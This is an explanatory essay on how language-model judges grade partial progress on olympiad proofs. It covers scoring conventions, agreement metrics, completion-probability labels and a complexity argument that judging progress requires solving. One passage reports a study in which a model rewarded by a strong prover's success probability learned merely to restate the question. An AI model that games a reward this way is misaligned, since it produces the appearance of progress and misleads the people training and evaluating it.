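# Why a judge that cannot solve a problem struggles to grade partial progress on it

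## How solutions are graded

Grading a solution to a mathematical problem means comparing it with what a full solution would need. If the problem has a short final answer, this is quick because the grader only has to check whether the answer matches. Every step of a proof has to hold, so the grader has to follow it line by line. Many attempts at a hard proof stop halfway or rest on a false claim, and then the grader must also decide how far the attempt got.

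Human experts have long graded solutions in mathematics competitions. This is slow and costly, so researchers increasingly use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to do it. These models are often good at recognising a finished solution but less reliable at scoring an unfinished or flawed one. One explanation is that judging how far an attempt has got depends on being able to solve the problem.

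### A language model as judge

A judge is the person or system that grades a solution. In recent research it is usually a general-purpose language model prompted to grade. The judge receives the problem and the attempt. It may also receive a reference solution (a correct solution to compare against) and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points on that problem, the remarks that earn none, and the deductions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the setup with both aids "Full" and the setup with neither "Blind".

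The judge returns either a pass-or-fail verdict or a score. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines pass-or-fail verdicts, using 1,000 olympiad proofs with expert grades. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) have the model return a whole-number score from 0 to 7, a written assessment explaining the score, and a list of errors. One of their prompts puts mathematical validity first and treats the marking scheme as advice, so a valid proof that takes another route loses no points. A stricter prompt requires the judge to follow the scheme. The prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena platform for testing models on competition problems, gives credit for an intermediate claim only if the attempt justifies it.

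### Three tasks that go by one name

Grading can mean judging whether a finished solution is right, finding the step where a wrong solution goes wrong, or scoring an incomplete attempt. A grader can easily do one of these well and another badly, as a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the last round of the American high school competitions, shows. The task is to find every k for which the sum of the kth powers of the entries in row n of Pascal's triangle is divisible by n + 1 for every n.

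The answer is all even k. A judge who knows this can reject a contestant's answer of "multiples of four" without reading the argument, but has to read it to find where it failed.

Now suppose another contestant tries n = 2. The row is 1, 2, 1, so the total is 2 + 2ᵏ, which is not divisible by 3 when k is odd. The contestant concludes that k must be even, and stops. Every line is correct, and the solution is obviously unfinished. It deserves very little credit because the hard part is showing that every even k works, but a judge has to know something about the rest of the proof to see that. Of the 286 students who handed in a paper on this problem, 129 scored exactly 1 point, according to Bajnok, Berman and Treviño in *Report on the 54th Annual USA Mathematical Olympiad*. Most of them probably earned it for a similar argument.

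Grading a flawed attempt requires judging how severe each error is, as well as detecting it. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) separates the two because a slip that the writer could fix in one line deserves a very different score from a false claim that invalidates the whole method.

Partial scores are useful mainly because most attempts at hard problems fail, and a right-or-wrong verdict does not distinguish between the failures. On Problem 2 of the same contest, 44 of 272 papers got full marks. A strict verdict would treat the other 228 alike, although 153 of them scored zero and 75 scored something in between. Most attempts by the leading models of 2025 also fell short. In the collection of proofs that Ma and colleagues assembled, even the strongest model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. Someone who wants to pick the most promising of sixteen failed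 attempts, or to reward a model in training for getting closer, needs a finer measure than pass or fail.

### The scale from 0 to 7

The usual finer scale comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants receive a whole number of points, up to seven, for each problem. The jury, made up of the national team leaders, approves the marking schemes before the contest. After the contest, the leaders and deputy leaders assess their own team's papers, coordinators from the host country assess them independently, and the two sides meet to decide the score.

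Competition graders mostly use the scale to record whether a contestant essentially solved the problem, rather than how far they got. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025), written for the people who write marking schemes for an American olympiad, explains that 5 to 7 points traditionally mean that the contestant essentially solved the problem, 0 to 2 mean that they did not, and 3 and 4 are rare. The convention is meant to make a contestant's total roughly seven times the number of problems they solved. The real scores on Problem 2 fit it almost perfectly, with 195 students scoring 0 to 2, 76 scoring 5 to 7, one scoring 3 and none scoring 4.

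Researchers who test AI judges tend to spread the scale more evenly. Ma and colleagues sort scores into four bands: incorrect (0), partial progress (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) and fully correct (7). Mahdavi and colleagues give their judge a phrase for each score, such as "partial progress" for 3, "substantial progress" for 4 and "one small flaw" for 5.

Average error treats mistakes of the same size alike, even when only one of them changes whether a problem counts as solved. For example, a judge that gives 5 where the experts gave 2 has marked an unsolved problem as solved, while a judge that gives 3 to a worthless attempt is also off by three points but still marks the problem as unsolved.

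### A marking scheme at work

In Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, contestants had to prove that a polynomial P has at least one root that is not real. P has degree n, real coefficients, and distinct nonzero roots. For some fixed degree k smaller than n, every degree-k factor of P with real coefficients has at least one coefficient equal to zero. For example, the only quadratic factors of (x² + 1)(x² + 4) with real coefficients are x² + 1 and x² + 4. Both lack an x term, and none of the four roots is real.

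*USAMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) gives the reference solution in full. The solution can be read as a proof by contradiction that starts by assuming all the roots are real.

Keep any k + 1 of them and throw the rest away. Every factor of the smaller polynomial is still a factor of P, so the condition about gaps survives, and one may as well assume that n = k + 1. Next, delete one root at a time. This produces n polynomials of degree n − 1, each with a gap. The gap cannot sit at the leading term, nor at the constant term, since no root is zero. That leaves n − 2 places for n polynomials, so two of them must have a gap in the same place. (This is the pigeonhole principle: with more pigeons than holes, some hole holds two.)

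Deleting both roots leaves a polynomial Q. The shared gap gives r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0, where b and c are the two relevant neighbouring coefficients of Q, and r₁ and r₂ come from the deleted roots. Since r₁ and r₂ are different, b and c must both be zero. This completes the proof because, by a lemma, a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients cannot have roots that are all real and all different.

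Ma and colleagues print a marking scheme for this problem with four checkpoints, whose points add up to 7.

| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to n = k + 1 and set it up | 1 |
| Use the pigeonhole principle to show that two of the polynomials share a gap | 2 |
| Deduce that Q has two neighbouring zero coefficients | 2 |
| Prove the lemma (1 point for a partial proof) | 2 |

The scheme also lists steps that earn no points, such as working out specific examples, naming a theorem without using it, or remarking that no root is zero. It caps a solution with a flawed lemma at 5 points and one that stops after the pigeonhole step at 3, and it deducts a point for a minor gap.

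In an invented attempt, the contestant assumes all roots are real, correctly explains why it is enough to consider n = k + 1, deletes the roots one at a time, counts n polynomials and n − 2 places, and concludes that two polynomials share a gap. The attempt ends with the line "By Rolle's theorem this is impossible when all the roots are real, so we are done."

The reduction earns 1 point and the pigeonhole step earns 2. The last line earns nothing because it only names Rolle's theorem. The theorem does appear in one proof of the lemma, but the contestant has neither stated the lemma nor shown that Q has neighbouring zeros. The total is 3, which is also the maximum for a solution that stops at this point. If the contestant had written "we may assume n = k + 1" without giving a reason, the score would be 2, because an unjustified reduction is on the list of things that earn nothing.

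The graders at the real contest probably would not have given 3, since they gave that score to only one student out of 272. An AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote this scheme from the reference solution, and the experts who reviewed such schemes for Ma and colleagues noted that simply adding up points does not fit well with the contest schemes available to them. In contest schemes, the points for separate parts often don't add up to the score for the whole. Chen describes two-part problems with the rule "2 + 2 = 7", where either half alone is worth 2 points and both together are worth 7. American contests are also stricter than the IMO about giving an incomplete solution more than 2 points. An expert score therefore always depends on a convention, and a marking scheme helps a judge partly by specifying which convention applies.

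### Measuring how well a judge agrees with experts

To test a judge, researchers let it score attempts that experts have already scored, and compare the two sets of numbers. Mean absolute error is the average distance between them, in points, regardless of direction. Bias is the average signed difference, judge minus experts. A positive bias means over-crediting, that is, scoring higher than the experts do, and a negative bias means under-crediting. If the experts' scores are y₁, …, yₘ and the judge's are z₁, …, zₘ, then

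mean absolute error = (|z₁ − y₁| + … + |zₘ − yₘ|) / m

bias = ((z₁ − y₁) + … + (zₘ − yₘ)) / m

Both bias and mean absolute error are needed, because a judge that scores half the attempts two points too high and the other half two points too low has a bias of zero but a mean absolute error of two points.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance. If p is the share of attempts to which they give the same score, and q is the share expected to match if each grader's scores were shuffled at random among the attempts, then kappa is (p − q) / (1 − q). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. This measure is harsh for a scale like 0 to 7 because a one-point disagreement counts as much as a seven-point one. Researchers therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two scores.

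Suppose five attempts receive these scores:

| Attempt | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The judge ranks the attempts perfectly but scores each one 2 points too high, so its mean absolute error is 2 and its bias is +2. Its scores never match the reference scores, though 12% would match by chance, so plain kappa is slightly negative, at −0.14. Weighted kappa is much higher, at about 0.60 (1 − 4/9.92), because the squared gap is 4 for every attempt, compared with an average of 9.92 if the scores were paired at random. The judge's scores correctly identify the best of the five attempts, but they can't be trusted to show whether a problem was solved, since raising attempt D from 3 to 5 reports it as essentially solved when it wasn't.

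Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade attempts at IMO and USAMO problems from 2025 in a single pass, with no reference solution. Its scores correlated reasonably well with human scores (0.67, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), but they were off by 2.3 points on average, mostly because it was too generous to attempts that deserved 4 or less. It came within one point of the human score on 32% of attempts, while giving every attempt the most common score would have done so on 56%.

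That comparison also shows how much the measures depend on the mix of attempts. If nearly all attempts deserve zero, a judge that always gives zero has a small average error without assessing progress at all. Kappa corrects for this by discounting the agreement expected by chance. But when one score dominates, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even though the graders rarely differ. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that no measure is reliable enough alone.

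Experts do not agree perfectly with each other either. Ospanov and colleagues had two annotators score 48 attempts at USAMO 2025 problems. The attempts were correct solutions with errors planted in them. The annotators gave the same score 58% of the time and differed by 0.62 points on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. On attempts like these, a judge with a mean absolute error of about 0.6 points would be as close to an expert as a second expert is.

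## What counts as partial progress

A marking scheme lists the steps that earn points without explaining why those steps count as progress. Researchers define progress in at least three ways: how many steps of a known solution the attempt contains, how strong the results it has proved are, and how much it has raised the chance of finishing. These definitions mostly agree on tidy attempts, so it helps to compare them on some untidy attempts at a small problem.

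Five points lie in a square with sides of length 1. The task is to prove that two of them are at most √2/2 (about 0.71) apart. The standard solution cuts the square into four smaller squares with sides of length 1/2. By the pigeonhole principle, two of the five points share a small square, so they are no further apart than its diagonal, which is √2/2.

| Attempt | What the contestant writes |
|---|---|
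| Dead end | A correct proof that no three of the points form a triangle with area above 1/2 |
| False step | Two points share a small square, so they are at most 1/2 apart |
| Restatement | Draw a disc of radius √2/4 around each point; it is enough to show that two discs touch or overlap |
| Other route | Cut the square into two equal halves; one half contains at least three points |
| Weaker bound | Cut the square into four strips of width 1/4; two points share a strip, so they are at most 1.04 apart |

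### Steps shared with a known solution

The standard solution has three steps: cut the square into four, find a small square that two points share, and measure its diagonal. If progress is the share of these steps that an attempt contains, the dead end and the restatement score zero and the false step scores two thirds. These scores seem about right, although weighting the steps equally is crude when the only real difficulty is thinking of the small squares.

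The other route also gets no credit, which is clearly wrong. Cutting the half that contains three points into two small squares puts two of those points in the same square, and the proof is nearly done. Mahdavi and colleagues soften the rule in one version of their grader by crediting an attempt that proves "the same or an equivalent" intermediate statement. But "one half contains three points" is not equivalent to any line of the standard solution, so a judge has to see how it leads to a proof in order to credit it.

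Step-matching works better when the steps are requirements of the task. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for training AI agents that operate software, defines progress as the fraction of acceptance checks that the current state passes. Looking something up leaves the score unchanged, and a wrong change can lower it by making a check that had passed fail. Every successful run has to pass all the checks, whatever route it takes. A proof has no such list of required steps, because another proof may skip every step of the reference solution.

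### The strength of what the attempt has proved

A grader can instead judge an attempt by what it proves, regardless of its method. The attempt with the weaker bound does well by this measure. Two points in the square are obviously at most 1.42 apart, and the contestant has lowered this bound to 1.04, with a target of 0.71. The attempt with the false step does badly because its conclusion is false and it establishes only that two points share a small square, even though correcting one number would complete the proof.

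This definition suits research, where a weaker theorem can be valuable even if no one ever proves the full one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) makes this case for improved bounds, new constructions and intermediate reductions, which later investigators can start from. The definition also needs no reference solution. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenProblemBench*, applied a version of it to AI attempts at 82 open problems in mathematics and physics. Four AI judges classified partial results as trivial (an easy special case or a standard application), nontrivial (an improved bound, a meaningful family of cases, or a useful reduction) or breakthrough (a result that removes a central obstacle).

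Weaker results have no common scale. A bound of 1.04 for all sets of five points and a bound of 0.71 for sets that include a corner are both weaker than the theorem, and neither implies the other. Even on a single scale, the bound does not measure how much work remains. The contestant with the strips only has to change the shape of the pieces, while someone else might reach 1.04 by a long calculation that cannot give a better bound. Reductions are even harder to grade. *OpenProblemBench* counts a reduction as nontrivial if it removes part of the difficulty, so the judge has to compare the difficulty of two unsolved problems. The four judges differed a good deal in practice. For one model, Kimi-K3, the share of unsuccessful attempts rated better than trivial ranged from 56% to 90% depending on the judge.

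True statements that lead nowhere are common in real attempts. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) sent their AI system's attempts at open problems to the mathematicians who had posed them, and received 21 reviews. Eight attempts contained useful partial progress, four had no apparent errors but little progress, and two correctly solved an easier problem than the one posed. The reviewers could tell these cases apart because they knew what a solution would need.

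### The chance of finishing

The third definition looks ahead. Take a solver S, which may be a person or a model, and fix how long S may work. The completion probability V(s) is the chance that S, continuing from the partial solution s, reaches a correct full solution. If the contestant adds a step a, then

progress of a = V(s + a) − V(s)

A step's progress can be negative. A finished correct solution has V = 1, so the progress of its steps sums to 1 minus S's initial chance of solving the problem. If S already solves the problem nine times in ten, that total is 0.1.

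The definition handles several hard-to-grade attempts well. The other route gets credit if S can see the second cut, even if no reference solution mentions it. A false step lowers the grade slightly if S would notice and repair it, and a lot if S would build on it. A restatement gets no credit unless S is better at the new version. That is quite possible, since someone who knows about packing discs might find the five-point problem easier in that form.

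A true lemma that never appears in the final proof can count as progress too, because it may show which strategy to try. *Prover Agent* (2025), on a system that writes computer-checked proofs, gives a lower bound for this effect. Suppose one of several strategies works, H₀ is the initial uncertainty about which, I is the information that the lemmas give about it, and r is the least chance of finishing with the right strategy. Then one attempt succeeds with probability at least

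r · exp(−H₀ + I)

With eight equally likely strategies and no lemmas, this is r/8. A special case that rules out half the strategies raises it to r/4. By contrast, *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) values lemmas by counting the successful proofs that use them. That count is easy to measure, but it gives no credit to a lemma that only guided the search, and it can't be calculated until a proof is finished.

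A step can have value that the probability of completing the current task doesn't measure. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, point out that writing a small script to reproduce a bug may not make a software agent much more likely to fix that bug, but the habit is worth reinforcing for other tasks. Likewise, a lemma that doesn't help with the current problem may be useful for a later one.

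### Progress for one solver and not for another

V depends on the solver as well as on the partial solution. If a lemma raises a strong solver's V from 0.2 to 0.7 but leaves a weak solver's at 0, it counts as progress of 0.5 for the strong solver and none for the weak one. Using the best possible solver doesn't fix this, because a solver that never fails has V = 1 everywhere, so no step counts as progress. Current frontier models probably have V close to 1 everywhere on the five-point problem.

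*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured V throughout language models' written reasoning, estimating it at each point from 128 sampled completions. A few insights raised V sharply, while tangents that looked promising lowered it. On problems from AIME 2024, an American competition with numerical answers, V rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of the correct solutions, depending on the model. As an example of a useful insight, the paper gives the identity n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)², which makes a 1989 contest problem easy and is quick to check but hard to think of.

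They also gave weaker models the opening of a stronger model's reasoning, and found that as little as 20% of it could enable a weaker model to solve problems it had been unable to solve. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, got a less encouraging result. They took problems that a model solved at most once in eight tries and supplied between 20% and 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On the mathematics problems that were this hard for all ten models tested, no model then solved more than 9.2%. On each model's own list of hard problems, the rates were 20% to 35%. The two results are consistent if a hint mainly helps a solver that was already fairly close, but the studies' models and problems differ too much to confirm this. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) likewise found that the value of a partial solution depends on the receiving model's competence as well as on how much of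 the solution it gets.

Irrelevant text also affects solvers unevenly. Li and Goyal took questions that all 15 of their models always answered correctly and inserted the beginning of a solution to a different question. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell only to 98%, while that of AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 on ordinary mathematics tests, fell to 33%.

### Labels from sampled completions

Nobody can calculate V exactly for a language model, but we can estimate it by having the model finish the partial solution several times and counting the successes. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The method needs only problems with known final answers, so it avoids the expense of having people label each step.

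Math-Shepherd grades a step by cutting the solution off after it and having a second model, the completer, finish the solution eight times. Under "soft" labelling, the step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. Under "hard" labelling, which the paper used for training, a step is good if at least one completion reaches the right answer. The paper compared its labels with human ones on 160 steps from grade-school word problems. With four completions from a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time. Labels made by matching steps to reference solutions did so 76% of the time or less.

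More samples did not keep improving the hard labels, because each one gives the completer another chance to repair a false step, and a single success is enough to label the step good. If the completer repairs a false step 30% of the time, the chance that the step is labeled good is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, with four samples and 94% with eight.

Later work found much noisier labels on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels on competition-style problems and found that they were 61% to 67% accurate. Larger completers were no better. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 63%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics scored 66%. Discarding completions that had openly corrected the step raised accuracy to 71% at best.

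Xie and colleagues object that whether a step is correct cannot depend on who continues from it. They are right, and this is a good reason not to use completion probability to detect errors. It is a weaker objection to using completion probability to measure progress, because a correct step can be useless and a flawed one can contain the key idea.

Final answers cause a separate problem because a solver can guess them. Bachmann and colleagues found that in 20% of correct solutions from the smallest model in one family, V stayed low until a sudden rise near the end, a pattern they link to guessing. Proofs avoid this problem, but someone has to check every sampled proof.

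### Measuring progress with a separate prover

*Math-Shepherd* scores a step by V, the chance of eventual success, after the step is taken. That score also depends on the earlier steps, so a poor step from a good position can outscore an excellent step from a bad one. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores the change in V. In its example, one step lowers V by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20, but a search that keeps the positions with the highest V keeps the first and drops the second. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies the same distinction to agents, calling the chance of eventual success "promise" and the relation between successive steps "progress".

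Setlur and colleagues also measure the change under a separate model, which they call the prover, rather than under the model they are training. The trained model's own V is a poor choice because V(s) already averages over whatever that model does next. Measured by its own V, the model's steps make zero progress on average, and rewarding them adds nothing to rewarding correct final answers.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A weak prover fails before and after almost every step, and a strong one succeeds before and after, so both give scores near zero. One way to strengthen a model is to let it try K times and keep a correct solution if it finds one, which turns a chance of V into 1 − (1 − V)ᴷ. Take a step that doubles V from 0.2 to 0.4:

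| Tries (K) | Before the step | After the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

Such provers guided a small model's search best at K = 4, ahead of K = 2 and K = 32. The largest of three models did better with the middle-sized model as its prover than with itself as prover.

They also looked at steps that only restate the question. A strong prover can still succeed from a restatement, so scoring the step by V, the prover's chance of success from that point, gives it nearly full marks, whereas the change in V is zero. When they rewarded a model with V under a strong prover, it learned only to rephrase the question. Scoring the change avoids that, but they counted a prover as good if it helped another model improve, which doesn't test whether its scores agree with expert graders about how far an attempt has got.

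### When every sample fails

Suppose a step raises a solver's chance of finishing a proof twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%. The step may be the main idea of the proof. But if 16 completions are sampled after it, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. When they all fail, the estimated chance of finishing is zero, as it almost certainly was before the step, so the step is graded as worthless. With the eight samples used in *Math-Shepherd*, the chance that all fail is 85%.

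Reducing the chance that every sample fails to below 5% takes 149 samples per step at V = 2% and 2,995 at V = 0.1%. Sampling this much takes a lot of compute. Even with eight completions per step, *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports using about 23,000 GPU hours to label roughly a million steps.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found this kind of error in real labels. They compared completion-based labels from four models with human labels for 3,400 solutions, and sorted the results by how often each model solved the problem from scratch. Labels that placed the first error too early, and so counted correct steps as wrong, were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solved. For a more capable completer, errors in the other direction were concentrated on problems it usually solved, where it could repair false steps. To correct the labels, they divide the measured V by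 the completer's success rate from scratch and cap the result at 1. This corrects for a weak completer only if at least one sample succeeds, because otherwise V stays at zero. They also leave out the problems the completer seldom solves, where a judge most needs help.

The same gap appears when researchers train models by rewarding correct answers. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a standard set of training problems. It failed to solve more than half of them in 32 tries each. If every attempt at a problem scores zero, a model trained with common methods learns nothing from that problem, even if some attempts were much better than others. To avoid this, Qu and colleagues start the model off with a short piece of a human-written solution. In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a second model that can see an expert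 solution, and restrict the learner to words that are likely under both models. This recovered a correct solution in up to 80% of the groups of attempts that had all failed.

Both remedies need someone to have solved the problem already. Stronger models would have this difficulty only on harder problems, but they would still have it. GPT-6-Astra, the best model in *OpenProblemBench*, solved 14% of the open problems on average across the four judges. On most of the rest, a modest number of completions sampled before a step would probably all fail, and so would those sampled after it, even if the step was good.

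## The argument that judging progress requires being able to solve

When every sampled completion fails, counting successes cannot separate a good step from a worthless one. A judge might still recognise the good step by reading it, as an experienced teacher often can. But there is a simple argument that a judge who cannot solve the problem will not do this reliably:

1. The worth of a partial solution depends on what completing it would take.
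2. Knowing what completing it would take requires a completion, or a reliable estimate of how hard one is to find.
3. A judge that cannot solve the problem has neither.

The argument's conclusion applies only to partial solutions, because a finished solution contains everything a judge needs to check it. The worth of an unfinished solution depends on the part that is missing. Defining progress as the probability of completion assumes the first premise. Counting the steps of a reference solution also depends on that premise, because whoever chose the steps knew how the solution ends.

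### When the judge knows a different solution

Being able to solve a problem may not be enough to grade partial progress on it. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that a judge who can solve the problem only by a different approach still has no fair basis for partial credit, because the judge has to see whether the approach used in the attempt can succeed.

In one attempt at the five-point problem, the contestant drew a disc of radius √2/4 around each point and remarked that it is enough to show that two discs touch or overlap. A judge who knows the standard solution, with its four small squares, knows that two discs must touch or overlap, but can't tell from that solution whether thinking about discs helps to prove it.

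The natural way to continue is to compare areas. If no two discs touched, all five would fit without overlapping in the region within √2/4 of the square. That region has an area of about 2.81, and the discs have a total area of only about 1.96, so comparing areas does not prove that any two touch. A cleverer argument about discs might still work, but the judge would have to look for it, and the four small squares would not help.

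### Turning a perfect judge into a solver

Conversely, anyone with a perfect judge of progress could solve the problem by always taking the step that the judge rates best. Judging progress perfectly is therefore at least as hard as solving the problem, apart from the work of asking the judge about each step.

A small logic puzzle makes this concrete. Each of the variables x, y, z and w is either true or false, and the task is to choose values that satisfy all five of these clauses:

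(x or y) (x or z) (x or w) (not-x or z) (not-x or not-z)

A clause holds if at least one of its two parts holds. A partial solution gives values to only some of the variables. Suppose the solver starts with x.

| First step | Clauses it satisfies | What the other clauses then require | Extends to a solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x true | 3 of 5 | z both true and false | No |
| x false | 2 of 5 | y, z and w all true | Yes |

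A judge who counts satisfied clauses prefers setting x to true, even though this leads to a dead end. Looking for mistakes doesn't help, because no clause is false yet after this step. The solver discovers the problem only at z, where either value makes a clause false.

A perfect judge would reject "x true" immediately. The solver then sets x false, asks about y, z and w in turn, and after four questions has the solution, with x false and the rest true. This saves little with four variables, which have only 16 combinations, but with 300 variables the solver asks 300 questions instead of trying up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

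A judge can check a full assignment without such foresight by reading the clauses one at a time and looking for a part that holds in each. For 300 variables and a thousand clauses this is tedious but easy, and the judge never has to consider any other assignment.

### The general reduction

Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, proves that the same trick works beyond logic puzzles, for all NP-complete problems. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

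In the proof, a solution is written as a string of zeros and ones. The solver checks whether any solution starts with 0. If one does, it keeps the 0, and otherwise it writes 1. It then repeats this for each remaining digit. Each check is a question of whether a given beginning extends to a solution. The rest of the string would confirm a yes, so the question is in NP. Because the original problem is NP-complete, the solver can translate each question into a new instance of that problem. A judge that could only tell whether a problem has a solution would therefore be enough to find one.

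*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the more familiar example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. But if someone has found only 50 mutual friends, the friendships among them do not show whether they are a good start. The 50 might belong to the group of 300, or they might be a school class with no other friend in common.

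Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, gives an apparent exception. A computer can quickly tell whether a whole number has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a very large number, and much of cryptography depends on this. So knowing that a solution exists may not help to find it, but being able to judge partial solutions would. For 8,051, which is 83 × 97, a judge who could tell whether some two-digit factor begins with 8, and then whether its next digit is 3, would reveal the factor digit by digit.

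The argument also applies to proofs. A fast method for NP-complete problems, if one existed, could find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof (one that a computer can check line by line) is not too long, as Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The limit on length matters when judging progress, because even a useless step can be part of a complete proof. Unlike setting x true in the puzzle, which rules out every solution, stating a true but useless lemma rules out nothing, since the contestant can ignore it and write a complete proof underneath. The correct remark about triangles in the five-point problem "extends to a solution" in this way, even though it doesn't help. A judge of proofs therefore has to determine how much work remains, which is harder than deciding whether an attempt can succeed at all.

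### What the reduction proves

The reduction shows that if no fast method can solve a family of problems, then no fast method can judge partial solutions to them exactly. It does not show that solving them is hard. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Fortnow believes the answer is no, and does not expect a proof in his lifetime.

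Computer scientists used to support such arguments with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT, the version of the logic puzzle with up to three parts in each clause, needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, the exponent in the new method's running time grows like n · log log n / √(log n), slightly slower than n. The method is still far from fast in the sense of P versus NP, and it doesn't help with some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. The reduction itself never depended on the hypothesis.

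We could conclude little about a particular judge and a particular olympiad problem even from a proof that P and NP differ. The proof would mean that every fast method fails on some instances, but Fortnow notes that programs could still work well on the instances people care about.

The solver in the reduction also has an unusually helpful judge. At each step the solver chooses between two values, and the judge gives an exact answer about each. A contestant writing a proof has no such short list of next steps and may never think of the good one. In principle a solver could build the proof letter by letter from a fixed alphabet, but then the judge would have to rate half-written words. A real grader scores whole attempts from 0 to 7, and most single steps don't change the score. A judge could therefore score every attempt correctly and still give the solver little help in choosing the next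 line.

### Judges that are usually right

No real judge is perfect, and even occasional errors can make the method fail. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, the judge's errors are independent, and one wrong choice ruins the attempt. If the judge chooses correctly 95% of the time, the solver succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Right choices per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
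|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

The same calculation in reverse weakens the case against judges that cannot solve the problem. A solver that finishes a 20-step problem only 1% of the time may still choose correctly at 79% of the steps, since 0.79²⁰ is about 0.01. If each step has two options, that is much better than chance. So a solver that almost always fails at a problem might still be a useful, though unreliable, judge of which of two attempts is on the right track.

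Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If a solver succeeds 36% of the time and can recognise a correct finished solution, five independent attempts produce at least one success about 89% of the time. This works only if the judge makes different mistakes each time. A judge that always rates the same dead end highly will lead the solver into it on every attempt.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies how errors build up when a judge's ratings of partial text guide a language model. The paper notes that computing the exact value of a partial text is usually infeasible, so in practice the ratings are approximations. In one of its examples, the ratings lag one step behind. The judge gives every option for the next step the same rating, so it can't help choose between them. Its rating shows whether the choice was good only one step later.

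A solver can use that late information if it can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a method that sometimes erases the last step, with a probability that depends on the ratings. They proved that for a broad class of rating errors, the result does not get worse as the text gets longer. Similarly, a mathematician who suspects after an hour that an approach is hopeless returns to an earlier point, and so does not need to have judged the approach correctly at the start. A grader has less freedom because the attempt is already written and must be scored now.

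### Chess players rate positions they cannot play out

Chess players seem to contradict the premise that a judge needs a completion or a reliable estimate. They constantly say that White is better in positions that nobody could analyse to the end. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations from the opening position, but players can tell that being a queen ahead is good without examining them.

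Chess players rely on estimates, so they satisfy the premise. It is harder to say whether someone can have good estimates without being good at the game. Shannon thought that stronger players make better evaluations. He also explained that a machine that knew whether each position was won, drawn or lost could play perfectly just by looking at the positions it could reach in one move and choosing the best.

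Such an evaluation exists for the game of Nim. Players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, and each column has two ones, so the player to move is losing. Anyone who knows this rule can judge a position exactly without playing it out, so judging it does not require a completion. But they can also win every winnable game, so Nim is not an example of judging well while playing badly.

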